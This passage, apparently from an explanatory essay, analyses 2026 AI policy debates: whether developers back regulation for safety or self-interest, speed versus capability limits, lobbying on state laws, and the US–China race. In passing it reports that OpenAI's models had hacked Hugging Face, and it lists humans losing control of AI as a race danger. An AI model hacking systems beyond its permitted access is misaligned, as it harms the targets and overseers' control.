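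However, the government acted against one company at a time instead of setting a common rule, and it published few criteria. A developer could therefore lose customers to a rival whose model officials had not yet examined. The restrictions covered only access to finished models, so Anthropic and OpenAI could continue their research.

### Safety or self-protection

Many people suspect that developers ask for regulation to protect their own position. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. Karpf argues that Amodei should not set the pace of a race that Anthropic, Amodei's own company, is winning. Amodei says Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before.

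A rule that applies to every developer can both improve safety and raise profits. Suppose three developers with equal market shares each spend $60 billion a year on research compute, and a new rule halves that spending. Each saves $30 billion. If slower improvement costs each of them $10 billion in sales, their yearly profits still rise by $20 billion. Their market shares stay equal, and the danger falls. An executive who cared only about safety and one who cared only about money would both support this rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that the same outcome is possible in their model of the race.

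A developer's general support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of its motives. Its position on specific rules may be better evidence, since the safest rule is not always the most profitable one.

Whether a rule limits speed or capability affects which developers it favors. If every developer has to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the leader is likely to stay ahead. Rivals can catch up if no developer may go beyond a fixed level of capability. The leader should therefore prefer a speed limit, and its rivals a capability limit. The November proposals partly fit this pattern. Anthropic, which many considered the leader, asked for a waiting period, while OpenAI, whose investors had complained that it was not catching up, asked for capability limits. But Amodei also proposed capability thresholds, which could hold back the leader first, and both companies gave safety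 reasons for their proposals.

Rules that required expensive paperwork from every developer would favour the largest firms. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt, which counts against the simplest version of the suspicion that such rules are meant to favour large firms.

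Companies also differ on preemption, which would stop American states from passing their own AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an OpenAI policy proposal described preemption in far more detail than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the bodies that would assess models. A company that mainly wanted relief from state laws would write such a proposal, but preemption is also easier to define than a safety test. Amodei wants states to be able to go further than federal law in most areas. He also thinks compliance should not protect a developer from lawsuits, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, so they are better evidence of concern about safety than a general call for rules would be.

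A company's lobbyists may also contradict its chief executive. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments had not yet required. Its request in August for a stronger SB 53 is also some evidence against the accusation, but by then its models had hacked Hugging Face, and opposing the law would have been harder to defend.

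The clearest test would be a bill that made AI safer but cost one developer more than its rivals. If that developer and its lobbyists supported the bill, self-interest would be a poor explanation for their support. Legislators could also ask each company for its internal estimates of how a proposed rule would affect its market share.

### Rivalry with China

The Trump administration's main argument against slowing down is that China would carry on. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first.

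The government also has an economic reason to avoid a slowdown. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI. A strict limit on development could lower share prices and reduce the savings of millions of voters. Investors' expectations can therefore affect the pace through politics, even when investors have no vote in the companies.

Whether a slowdown would let China win depends on how far behind it is. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. Comparisons of released models probably understate the gap, because American developers keep stronger models to themselves. China's largest technology companies also have much less to spend on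 chips than American ones. But many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and American companies worry that these models are closing the gap.

If only American developers observed a 60-to-90-day wait, and it set them back by the two to five months that Lifland estimates, they would probably stay ahead if their lead were seven months, but might not if it were four. Chinese developers might take longer to move ahead than these figures imply, because it is easier to match an existing model than to build a better one. Bessent's argument is therefore strong against a long halt by the United States alone and fairly weak against a short wait.

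Amodei rejects a halt for a similar reason, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that the United States can protect that lead by restricting exports of advanced chips. He also wants the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on safety where they can, and has welcomed White House steps towards a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

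Lifland thinks this would not provide nearly enough time, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He thinks the United States and China would therefore probably need an agreement. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and was determined to build superintelligence, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The main weakness of this plan is that the United States would give up part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree.

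Rendall and colleagues question whether winning the race would make the United States safe at all. They describe three dangers:

- The United States might lose.
- The race might start a war, for example because one side feared that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage.
- People might lose control of the AI, in which case it would hardly matter which country had built it.

They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could create the rival it is trying to beat, because seeing it race would give Chinese leaders more reason to race too. Intentions are hard to observe and can change quickly, so an American government could not rely on this judgement alone. It would also need a way to check what Chinese developers were doing, but the signatories of the July statement say that the tools for a verified slowdown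 do not yet exist.
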